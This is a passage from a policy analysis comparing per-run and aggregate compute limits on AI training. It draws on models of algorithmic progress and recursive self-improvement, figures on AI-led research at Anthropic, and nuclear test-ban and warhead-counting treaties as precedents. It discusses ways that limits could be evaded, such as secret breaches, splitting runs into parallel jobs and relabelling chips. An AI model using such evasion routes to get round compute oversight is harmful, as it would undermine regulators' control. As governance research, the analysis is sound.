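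However, the figure of 155 doesn't measure what such a cap would do, because the proposed limit is a million times higher than 10^18 FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in about five minutes. If developers had already been able to train with 10^23 FLOP in 2017, switching to the Transformer would have gained them the whole factor of 846 at once. They would have reached the same total of 21,400 by 2025 with no growth in compute. After the switch, the other methods would have added a factor of only about 25 in eight years, or 1.5 a year.

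That slower rate would make a regulator's job much easier. To hold capabilities constant for three years, the regulator would have to lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 3 × 10^23, rather than to the 3.7 × 10^22 required if efficiency improved threefold each year. But the rate of 1.5 times a year is an average for a period after a major discovery, and it leaves out most improvements in data and post-training. If someone found a successor to the Transformer that worked well at 10^24 FLOP, capabilities could jump without anyone exceeding the limit.

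### Discovery in small runs

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already easy to see at 10^15 FLOP, where the Transformer needed less than a sixth of the LSTM's compute. Gundlach and colleagues used eight V100s and runs of less than 10^18 FLOP to find that this advantage grew with compute. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would not have prevented either discovery.

Other methods are harder to recognise. Suppose a method has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.1 at 10^20 FLOP, meaning it needs ten times as much compute as the old one, and the gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The gain would reach 0.8 at 10^23 FLOP and 1.6 at 10^24. A researcher who tested the method only at 10^20 FLOP would drop it, but one who compared several sizes could see that it would overtake the old method just below the limit. If the gain were 0.01 at 10^20 FLOP, the method would not break even until nearly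 10^27. Nobody could use it under the limit, and few researchers would have reason to pursue it.

The 2020 rule for dividing compute shows how small experiments can mislead. Later researchers traced its error partly to the small models it was based on. A comparison at 10^20 FLOP would have shown almost no difference between this rule and the newer one, but by 10^23 FLOP the older rule was wasting about nine-tenths of a developer's compute. Small experiments also often overstate the benefits of a change. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small runs and disappoint in large ones.

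Forethought adds that large runs make good ideas easier to notice. At small scale, a careless implementation of a new method may lose to a well-tuned old one, but if the new method's potential gain at large scale is 1,000-fold, even a poor version might achieve 100-fold. A per-run limit therefore probably slows the discovery of such methods somewhat, as well as their use. At 10^24 FLOP the effect on discovery may be modest, because both of the large improvements that Gundlach and colleagues identified are already clear in runs well below that size.

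### Mixture-of-experts models and post-training

Mixture-of-experts models may be a third large improvement that depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues did not test them and instead took a constant twofold gain from earlier work, but Forethought points to two studies that found larger gains that grow with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP, while *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates a factor of 20 at only 10^20 FLOP. The studies differ on the size of the gain and how fast it grows, but both suggest that the twofold figure is too low.

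If they are right, even more of past progress depended on scale than the original paper estimated. This partly supports a cap, which would stop the gain from growing further. But developers would already have a sevenfold or twentyfold gain at sizes far below 10^24 FLOP, and they would keep it under a cap at that level.

Evidence on post-training is much thinner. Developers now improve models' reasoning partly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it solves one problem in ten, a thousand attempts produce about a hundred successes to learn from, but if it solves one in 10,000, they will probably produce none. Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than larger ones, and thinks the method's benefits probably depend strongly on scale.

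No one has measured how the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. Reinforcement learning follows several other training stages, each of which affects the result. Its main benefit may also be that models handle unfamiliar tasks better, and Forethought knows of no accepted way to measure that. Epoch AI thinks that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, though people could have had the idea at that scale. GPT-2 took only about 10^21 FLOP, so this does not show that the method needs more than 10^24. If reasoning training starts to pay off at a scale below the limit, the limit might leave post-training almost unaffected.

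### Gains waiting for larger runs

A limit on use without an equal limit on discovery creates a store of unused improvements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is an index of capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, with A and T measured on a common scale. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Beyond that point they have no effect until someone trains with more compute.

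Suppose a per-run limit holds T at 100 and A is also 100, so C is 10,000. The table shows what happens if governments later lift the limit and developers increase T to 1,000, depending on how far research advanced in the meantime.

| Research under the limit | A | C while T is 100 | C when T reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Slowed | 300 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
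| Continued at full speed | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

While the limit applies, all three cases look the same from outside. Once it ends, the developers that continued their research gain ten times as much as they would from the extra compute alone. The same happens if a developer secretly breaks the limit. Real methods are less extreme, since most give some benefit at every size.

An aggregate limit tight enough to slow experiments would leave fewer improvements waiting to be used at large scale, because researchers would have discovered fewer. It would also take away the hardware needed for an immediate jump. Under a per-run limit, the example developer keeps its 100,000 chips and could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP 29 days after the limit ended. If an aggregate limit had held it to 79 H100-equivalents, the number that keeps a year-long run below 10^24 FLOP, it would first have to buy nearly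 the whole fleet again.

Under a looser cap of 50,000 chips, the developer could still do runs of 10^26 FLOP and would use most new methods as it found them. Few unused methods would build up, but only because the cap had let capabilities rise all along. A yearly budget of operations that let the developer keep its chips would not delay a large run after the limit ended, though the developer would have done fewer experiments.

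Slowing discovery doesn't remove the potential gain. Forethought notes that an idea that would give a threefold gain today might give a 100-fold gain if researchers found it later and used it in a much larger run. After an aggregate limit ended, larger experiments would also make such ideas easier to spot. But researchers would still need time to find them, so the jump would be less sudden than if the methods were ready to use.

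Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to expect a smaller store. Developers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they were planning ever larger runs. A limit that prevented those runs would give them less reason to look for such methods and more reason to look for ones that help below the limit. That would reduce the jump after the limit ended, but it would also make the limit less effective while it lasted. Developers that expected the limit to be temporary might keep preparing for larger runs anyway.

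### Better data as a rival explanation

Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms and larger training runs account for all measured progress. Its analyst's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with a range of 2- to 50-fold. At that rate, a developer would need only a millionth as much compute to reach the same capability six years later. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, but their designs do not look different enough to explain a gain of that size. Epoch thinks better training data accounts for much of it.

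The argument draws on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025), which compares Llama 2, trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Distillation can also produce large apparent savings in compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its parent's performance with 3% of the parent's training compute, though the 3% excludes the compute used to train the parent. Epoch observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain this improvement.

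Gundlach and colleagues could not test this explanation, because they compared designs trained on the same data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, varied both the design and the data. It combined public model designs and public data collections from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy question sets. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. When both improved together, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year, about half the rate the draft treaty assumes.

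These runs are tiny, and the balance could reverse in larger ones. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, while large models can learn from nearly everything. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helps when compute is scarce but that not filtering is best when there is enough compute. Many improvements to model design, by contrast, exist to keep very large runs stable, so they show little benefit in small experiments.

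If data gains shrink with scale, a per-run limit would preserve them by keeping developers at scales where careful data selection still helps. Researchers could also keep looking for better data in small comparisons, which only a limit on total compute would reduce. However, most of the collections in the experiment come from the same archive of web pages, and developers can filter a fixed archive only so well. Epoch AI also notes that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but does not let a developer exceed the most capable model anyone has trained. A per-run limit that prevented developers from building larger models to distill from would therefore hold back some data progress too.

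The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has observed that many past data improvements look like work that automated researchers could do by trial and error, the way Karpathy's agent tested changes to training code.

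## How each limit acts when AI improves AI

Human researchers need chips only for their experiments, but AI agents that do research also run on chips themselves. Whenever an agent plans tests, writes code or reads results, it uses inference compute from the same fleet that trains models. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A limit on total compute therefore restricts both the automated researchers and their experiments, while a per-run limit restricts only the largest experiments.

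### A model with two inputs

Let K be the compute a developer uses for experiments, and L its research labour, whether human or AI. Speed is the rate at which its algorithms improve, and all three start at 1. Economists often combine two inputs with a function that, with equal weights, is

speed = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

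Suppose AI raises L to 100 while K stays at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the speed is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. With an elasticity of 1, the speed is 10. At the lower elasticity, most of the new labour is wasted, since L = 10 would already give a speed of 1.82 and even unlimited labour could not raise it above 2.

Suppose an aggregate limit takes away half the developer's chips. AI does nearly all the research, so K falls to 0.5 and L to 50, and the speeds fall to 0.99 and 5. Under a per-run limit, the developer would keep all its chips, so the speeds would stay at 1.98 and 10. The table adds three other elasticities and shows the ceiling that speed approaches as labour grows without limit.

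| Elasticity | Speed at K = 1, L = 100 | Speed with half the compute | Ceiling at K = 1 | Ceiling at K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.83 | 5.9 | 3.0 | About 30 | About 15 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | None | None |
| 2.58 | 35 | 18 | None | None |

Halving all compute halves the speed in every row. When the elasticity is below 1, the loss is permanent because the limit also halves the ceiling on speed, which no improvement in the AI researchers can overcome. When the elasticity is 1 or more, enough additional AI labour can make up for the missing chips.

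A limit on total compute slows progress less while people do the research, because it doesn't reduce human labor. If L is 1 and entirely human, halving K slows progress only to 0.67 of its original rate with an elasticity of 0.5, or 0.71 with an elasticity of 1. The same cap slows progress more as AI takes over the work.

A developer that has been dividing its chips badly can reduce the slowdown from losing some of them by dividing the rest better. Suppose that in the first row half the fleet runs the AI researchers and half runs experiments. Moving chips until ten-elevenths of the fleet runs experiments would raise K to 1.82, cut L to 18 and increase the speed from 1.98 to 3.3. If the developer lost half its fleet and divided the remaining chips the same way, its speed would be 1.65, only a sixth below the original 1.98.

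### Better software on the same chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the amount of AI labour as

AI labour = A × inference compute / c

where A is the quality of the algorithms and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. After the halving above, this would bring L back from 50 to 100. With an elasticity of 1, the speed would recover from 5 to 7.1, but with an elasticity of 0.5 it would barely change, because experiments would still be scarce. If the better algorithms also halved the compute each experiment needs, the developer would be back at its original speed in both cases.

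The training efficiency of algorithms doubles in under eight months at the threefold yearly improvement Barnett cites, and in about a year and a half at METR's lower figure of 1.6. Inference efficiency may improve faster or slower. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a separate quantity with its own feedback loop, in which more efficient inference allows more agents to run, and those agents improve its efficiency further. Much of the work of improving inference requires no training run, so a per-run limit would not apply to it.

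Whether the loop accelerates depends on two more numbers. In Whitfill and Wu's model,

yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × speed^λ

where θ is a constant, φ describes how past progress affects the next discovery, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for wasted effort when many researchers work at once. If the elasticity is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is more than 1. With an elasticity of exactly 1 and equal weights, φ + λ/2 has to be more than 1. Below 1, φ alone has to be, in which case a constant team of humans would eventually have produced the explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

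None of these conditions depends on the number of chips, so a fixed aggregate limit would change how quickly the loop runs, but not whether it accelerates. If AI does all the labour and λ is 1, halving the fleet doubles the length of each stage, so a leap that would have taken six months takes a year. If λ is 0.5, it takes about eight and a half months. This is a problem for supporters of aggregate limits, because the hard ceiling exists mainly where an explosion was unlikely anyway.

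The analysis so far has assumed a fleet of constant size, but developers use the revenue from better models to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a fuller version of their model, and cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a developer's fleet would otherwise grow at that rate, an aggregate limit that froze it would leave the developer after two years with about an eleventh of the chips it would have had, whereas a per-run limit would let the fleet keep growing.

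### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if compute can easily replace labour, the developers should have used far more compute per employee. Their 27 yearly observations give an elasticity of 2.58, so when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%.

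Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. It replaces raw compute with research compute divided by training compute, which measures how many such experiments a company can run. Each operation became cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

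Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. With a fixed ratio, the second version in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make its result badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, because Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's training money that year did not go to the final runs of released models.

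The first estimate is also less stable than it looks. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, although by their own conditions an elasticity below 1 implies a hard ceiling. At 0.89, however, that ceiling would be around 300 times the starting speed, too high to matter for a long time.

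### How large a useful experiment has to be

The second version matters for policy because it is the only one in which a per-run limit could directly hold back research. Suppose the example developer uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year on experiments, and a useful experiment takes a tenth of the compute used to train the model it is meant to improve.

| Situation | Size of a useful experiment | Experiments a year |
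|---|---|---|
| No limit, preparing a model of 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 50 |
| Half the compute, same planned model | 10^25 FLOP | 25 |
| Half the compute, planned model half as large | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 50 |
| Per-run limit of 10^24, seeking methods for a model of 10^26 | 10^25 FLOP | None allowed |
| Per-run limit of 10^24, seeking methods for a model of 10^24 | 10^23 FLOP | 5,000 |

The per-run limit stops all research on methods for the larger model, which the developer could not train anyway, but allows a hundred times as many experiments on methods for models it can train. Whitfill and Wu's formula defines the frontier as whatever the company itself trains, so the formula, taken literally, implies that a per-run limit would speed up research. The aggregate limit would also not reduce the number of experiments if the developer shrank its models in proportion.

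A per-run limit therefore slows research only if the important discoveries require experiments above the limit. If researchers can learn about a 10^26 FLOP model from experiments that use a thousandth of its compute, each experiment needs only 10^23 FLOP, and the limit doesn't constrain them. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this kind of extrapolation. A constant factor doesn't change their conclusions, but AI researchers that predicted large runs better than people do would raise it, and a per-run limit would then restrain research less and less.

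### The dispute over a compute bottleneck

Epoch AI argued from evidence in other industries that a shortage of compute would soon stop the loop. It cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which in the model above allows at most a fivefold acceleration. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note.

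He doubts that elasticity estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. Economists usually make these estimates from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands. In the model, doubling L from 1 to 2 gives a speed of 1.33 with an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.41 with an elasticity of 1, a difference that a noisy study could easily miss. At L = 100, the speeds are 1.98 and 10. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around a plentiful input, but fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

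The manufacturing data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. The survey is very small and its answers are guesses, but it supports his point that counting only the number of workers leaves out much of what better AI would contribute.

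Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A sceptic would answer that only near-frontier experiments count and their number stays fixed. Davidson replies, as he did to Josephson, that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years. This is good evidence against an absolute bottleneck, but weaker evidence about how much the scarcity slows progress, because the number of researchers and their funding grew enormously over the same decade and may have hidden a slowdown.

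He gives the most weight to two other points. First, he thinks that if unlimited, maximally capable AI researchers arrived today, they could speed up progress more than tenfold by designing better experiments, running smaller ones, stopping failures early and improving every part of the software. Most elasticities from other industries imply a smaller maximum speedup. Second, AI can improve in several ways, such as through better data or better tools for existing models, so limited compute stops the loop only if it holds back all of them.

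A sceptic can accept a low ceiling, an option Davidson himself thinks is worth exploring. Cunningham and colleagues also show how a fast loop could stall on whatever AI does not improve. If AI can reduce only one of two equal parts of a model's compute cost, the total can fall by at most half. They expect growth spurts where results take few resources to check, such as faster inference, but less help from AI with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

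Some experimental evidence supports the sceptics. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. This suggests that L = 100 is generous for present agents, since a hundred times as many of them would mostly find the same improvements. However, the study covers one narrow task, and future agents may not level off as today's do.

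Davidson's best guess corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. Even on his view, an aggregate limit that halved total compute would at first roughly halve the speed of algorithmic progress. A per-run limit would slow it much less, because nearly everything he lists that capable AI researchers could do involves small experiments or none.

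### How much research AI does now

The model assumes that AI supplies most of the labour, which is not yet the case. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

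Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company admits that no standard method exists and that AI systems helped rate the work of AI systems. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If 26% of a project took no time and nothing else changed, the project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. People still have to check the results, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

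Estimates of the gain in speed vary widely. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. His result depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. In a survey reported with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain. Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier one, included in the company's February risk report, for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own gains.

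Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to test whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating with no growth in chips or staff. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score combining many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, and tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. To keep up that pace without more chips or staff, each seven-point gain would have to triple research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so a fourfold gain works out to only 9% per point. The researchers conclude that the loop does not sustain itself yet but is getting stronger.

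The 15% threshold is as uncertain as the figures behind it. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, while research effort triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already exceed it at 9% per point. If the true gain from AI is twofold instead of fourfold, it amounts to about 4% per point, which is below both the 15% and 7% thresholds. Rapid growth in the compute that agents use raises the threshold. If research effort has recently grown ninefold a year instead of threefold, and efficiency has still only tripled, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is about 31%.

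Developers could narrow this range by publishing how much they spend on agents, experiments and staff. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what laboratories spend on inference for research. Under an aggregate limit, a regulator would need that figure to know how much AI labour the limit allowed. The question has also come up in proposals for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI develops its own successors without people. Amodei runs Anthropic, whose index suggests that AI-led work can grow from almost nothing to a quarter of the total in six months.

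## Nuclear test limits and warhead limits as precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union tried both kinds of limit on nuclear weapons. In 1974 they agreed to cap the size of each underground test but not the number of tests. In separate agreements they capped the number of missile launchers, and later warheads, but did not restrict the laboratories that designed the weapons. At least one draft treaty on AI cites both kinds of limit as models.

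### The 150-kiloton limit

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons (kt), or thousands of tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kt. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, which banned underground weapons tests above 150 kt. According to PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament, the two governments also agreed to limit their tests "to a minimum". They gave no figure, so either side could conduct any number of tests up to 150 kt.

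The threshold was a political choice. Timerbaev (2007) recounts in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the diplomats left the number blank in the text for the two leaders to fill in at their summit. Ernest Graves, an American general, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Ernest Graves* that he and his colleagues got the limit raised to 150 kt, three times the original proposal, because they did not want the treaty to restrict American weapons without a tangible benefit.

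The limit took effect on 31 March 1976, almost 21 months after the signing. Graves saw a need to speed up tests of larger weapons before then, and the official list published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, includes a series of high-yield tests in March 1976. A per-run limit announced that far ahead would likewise give AI developers time to finish their largest runs first.

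For years neither country ratified the treaty, but each announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, after long arguments about measurement.

### Measuring a test from abroad

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does, and instruments in other countries can record them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains how analysts work out an explosion's yield from these recordings. After establishing that the source was an explosion, they measure the size of a particular wave and correct it for distance and for conditions at the recording station to get a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into kilotons by comparing it with explosions of known yield.

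The comparison explosions were American and French, and analysts had calibrated the conversion for the test site in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits waves strongly, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American test of the same yield. If this difference doubled the apparent yield, a legal 100 kt test would have looked like an illegal 200 kt test.

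Even with the right correction, yield estimates vary. Government officials often described the uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that the true yield lay between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. Averaging three independent methods, each with that uncertainty, would reduce it to a factor of 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that calibrating the Soviet site with explosions of known yield could reduce it to about 1.3, a level seismologists had already achieved in Nevada.

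The Reagan administration told Congress in 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150 kt limit. But the same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. If a country tests at exactly 150 kt, about half of those tests should measure slightly above it. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for the different geology of the two countries' test sites.

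Scatter in the yield estimates gives a cheat little protection. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 300 kt test has only about a 2.5% chance of being measured at 150 kt or less, and each further test adds to the risk of exposure. van der Vink and Paine later argued that opponents of a test ban had misrepresented the uncertainty as a fatal flaw so that testing could continue. Paine had himself argued for tighter limits, but a joint experiment in 1988 supports his view of the science. American scientists measured a Soviet test on site, while seismologists estimated its yield from seismic waves. Sykes and Ekstrom report in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* that the seismic estimate was 113 kt, very close to the on-site result.

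Weapon designers could also break the limit by accident, since nobody knows a device's exact yield until it explodes. The Nuclear Museum records that Soviet negotiators raised this problem and that the two governments agreed not to count one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations. An AI developer needs such an allowance less, because it can count operations during a run and stop before the limit.

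### New warheads below the line

The Office of Technology Assessment found that the limit did not reduce the amount of testing or prevent new types of warhead. The United States carried out about 20 tests a year between 1970 and 1985. A reference book on American weapons, hosted by FAS, lists five new warheads due to enter production in 1983: one each for ship-launched cruise missiles, ground-launched cruise missiles, the Pershing II ballistic missile and the MX ballistic missile, plus the B83 bomb. The B83 has a maximum yield of about 1,200 kt, eight times the test limit.

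Designers could develop such weapons because a large warhead works in two stages. A small first explosion, the primary, sets off a much larger secondary. A primary typically yields less than 15 kt, so they could test it at full power under the treaty. They could then test a lower-energy version of the secondary, compare the measurements with a computer model, and use it to calculate the full yield. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) shows that American tests from 1980 to 1984 clustered at 5–15 kt, with another peak at the higher yields the treaty allowed. The tests in the 5–15 kt cluster were probably mostly of primaries.

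Earlier tests helped too. The W87, the warhead for the MX missile, yields about 300 kt. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a private website, certifying it took ten tests, including one at full yield before March 1976, and its design derives from a device that yielded 250 kt in a 1973 test. The W87 is therefore good evidence that the treaty did not stop new warheads, but weaker evidence that designers could have done without large tests.

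The treaty did have some effect on the largest weapons. FAS argued that it reduced the explosive force of new warheads, and the Heritage Foundation complained in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) that it kept the United States from developing the best weapons for attacking hardened targets. They disagreed about whether this was good. The size of the effect is hard to judge because, as Graves explained, the yield a weapon needs depends on the accuracy of its missile, and missiles were becoming more accurate anyway.

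### A limit of one kiloton

In the 1980s many supporters of arms control wanted a much lower limit. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to withhold money for American tests above 1 kt if the Soviet Union also stayed below that level and accepted monitoring. It dropped the measure before a summit that autumn, then passed a similar one in 1987.

Von Hippel and colleagues chose a limit of 1 kt because modern primaries contain a little fusion fuel that boosts their yield, and this boosting hardly works in explosions smaller than about 1 kt. Designers could not learn from a smaller test whether the boosting would work, so a strict 1 kt limit would have prevented new types of weapon with yields above a few kilotons. Under a 150 kt limit, designers could test every primary in full.

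Some officials wanted to keep testing the reliability of existing weapons, so von Hippel and colleagues considered adding a quota of about one test a year at 5–15 kt. This would have covered reliability tests at their existing rate, about one in 20 American tests, but left little room for new designs. Certifying even a modestly improved warhead took about ten tests, or six months' worth at the rate of the time. Under the quota, it would have taken ten years and left no tests for reliability.

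The weapons laboratories replied that more than a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had developed reliability problems, and that tests had helped find or fix three-quarters of those. Ray Kidder, a former weapons designer, reviewed several published cases and concluded that none showed a need to test weapons that had already been thoroughly tested. Much of the evidence was secret, so outsiders could not settle the argument.

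Others thought 1 kt was still too high. A 1986 article published by FAS warned that countries would feel pressure to test just below that limit and that disputes about violations would continue. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, would have allowed only nuclear releases small enough to take place safely in an occupied building.

Monitoring was also much harder at that level. The Office of Technology Assessment found that other countries could reliably monitor tests above 10 kt. A smaller explosion in a large underground cavity could produce seismic waves up to 70 times weaker at low frequencies, and monitors might mistake it for a mining blast or a small earthquake. They would need many instruments inside the Soviet Union to detect it. The office suggested starting at 10 kt and lowering the limit as countries gained experience with such a network. It also warned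 against setting the limit just below the yield needed for especially useful tests, since a country could then gain a lot from a slight breach.

The two governments never adopted a low threshold. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would ban all nuclear explosions, has not entered into force, though the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) observes that the nuclear powers have nevertheless maintained their arsenals. It also concludes that low-yield tests would not let less experienced states master weapons more advanced than those they could build without testing.

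### Several explosions at once

The Soviet Union also used nuclear explosions for civil engineering. A country could have learned about weapons from these too, and the 1974 treaty did not cover them. The Ford Library Museum's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, an American government account from 1976, describes that treaty as incomplete without the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which the two countries signed in May 1976.

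Engineers sometimes wanted to set off several devices together, for example to dig a canal. According to FAS, the treaty limited each explosion to 150 kt and a group to 1,500 kt in total. Under the treaty text reproduced by the National Academies, a group could exceed 150 kt in total only if observers could identify each explosion in it. Without that condition, one explosion of 1,000 kt might have passed for seven smaller ones.

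The treaty thus limited each explosion and the total for each group of explosions, but not the number of groups a country could set off. A rule for AI training runs could borrow the condition about identification, with the regulator counting a developer's parallel jobs as one run unless the developer showed that they were separate.

### Ceilings on launchers and warheads

SALT I, signed in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles. The United States had 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads per missile. Both countries were learning to put several on one missile, and they added thousands of warheads over the following decade. A cap on the number of AI chips would have the same weakness if it did not account for their speed.

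SALT II, signed in 1979, tried to account for this. It limited missile launchers and heavy bombers to 2,400, to fall to 2,250, and set lower limits for missiles that carried several warheads. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted towards those lower limits, whatever it held. The United States never ratified the treaty.

START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so inspectors did not have to look inside every missile. The American Trident II missile counted as eight. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. Each of the first 150 American bombers with such missiles counted as ten, though it could carry 20.

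New START took effect in 2011 and set limits of 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted the warheads on each missile but counted every bomber as one warhead. The table shows how far the official totals could differ from the number of weapons.

| American force | Weapons carried | START I count | New START count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Trident II missiles with 8 warheads each | 800 | 800 | 800 |
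| 100 Trident II missiles with 4 warheads each | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 50 bombers with 16 bombs each | 800 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 bombers with 20 long-range cruise missiles each | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |

Governments accepted the discount for bombers partly because bombers take hours to reach their targets, which makes them less useful in a surprise attack. But the discount also encouraged governments to arm bombers with bombs, because more weapons could then fit under a ceiling. An aggregate compute limit that counted chips used for serving at a tenth of their speed would similarly encourage developers to label more of their chips as serving chips.

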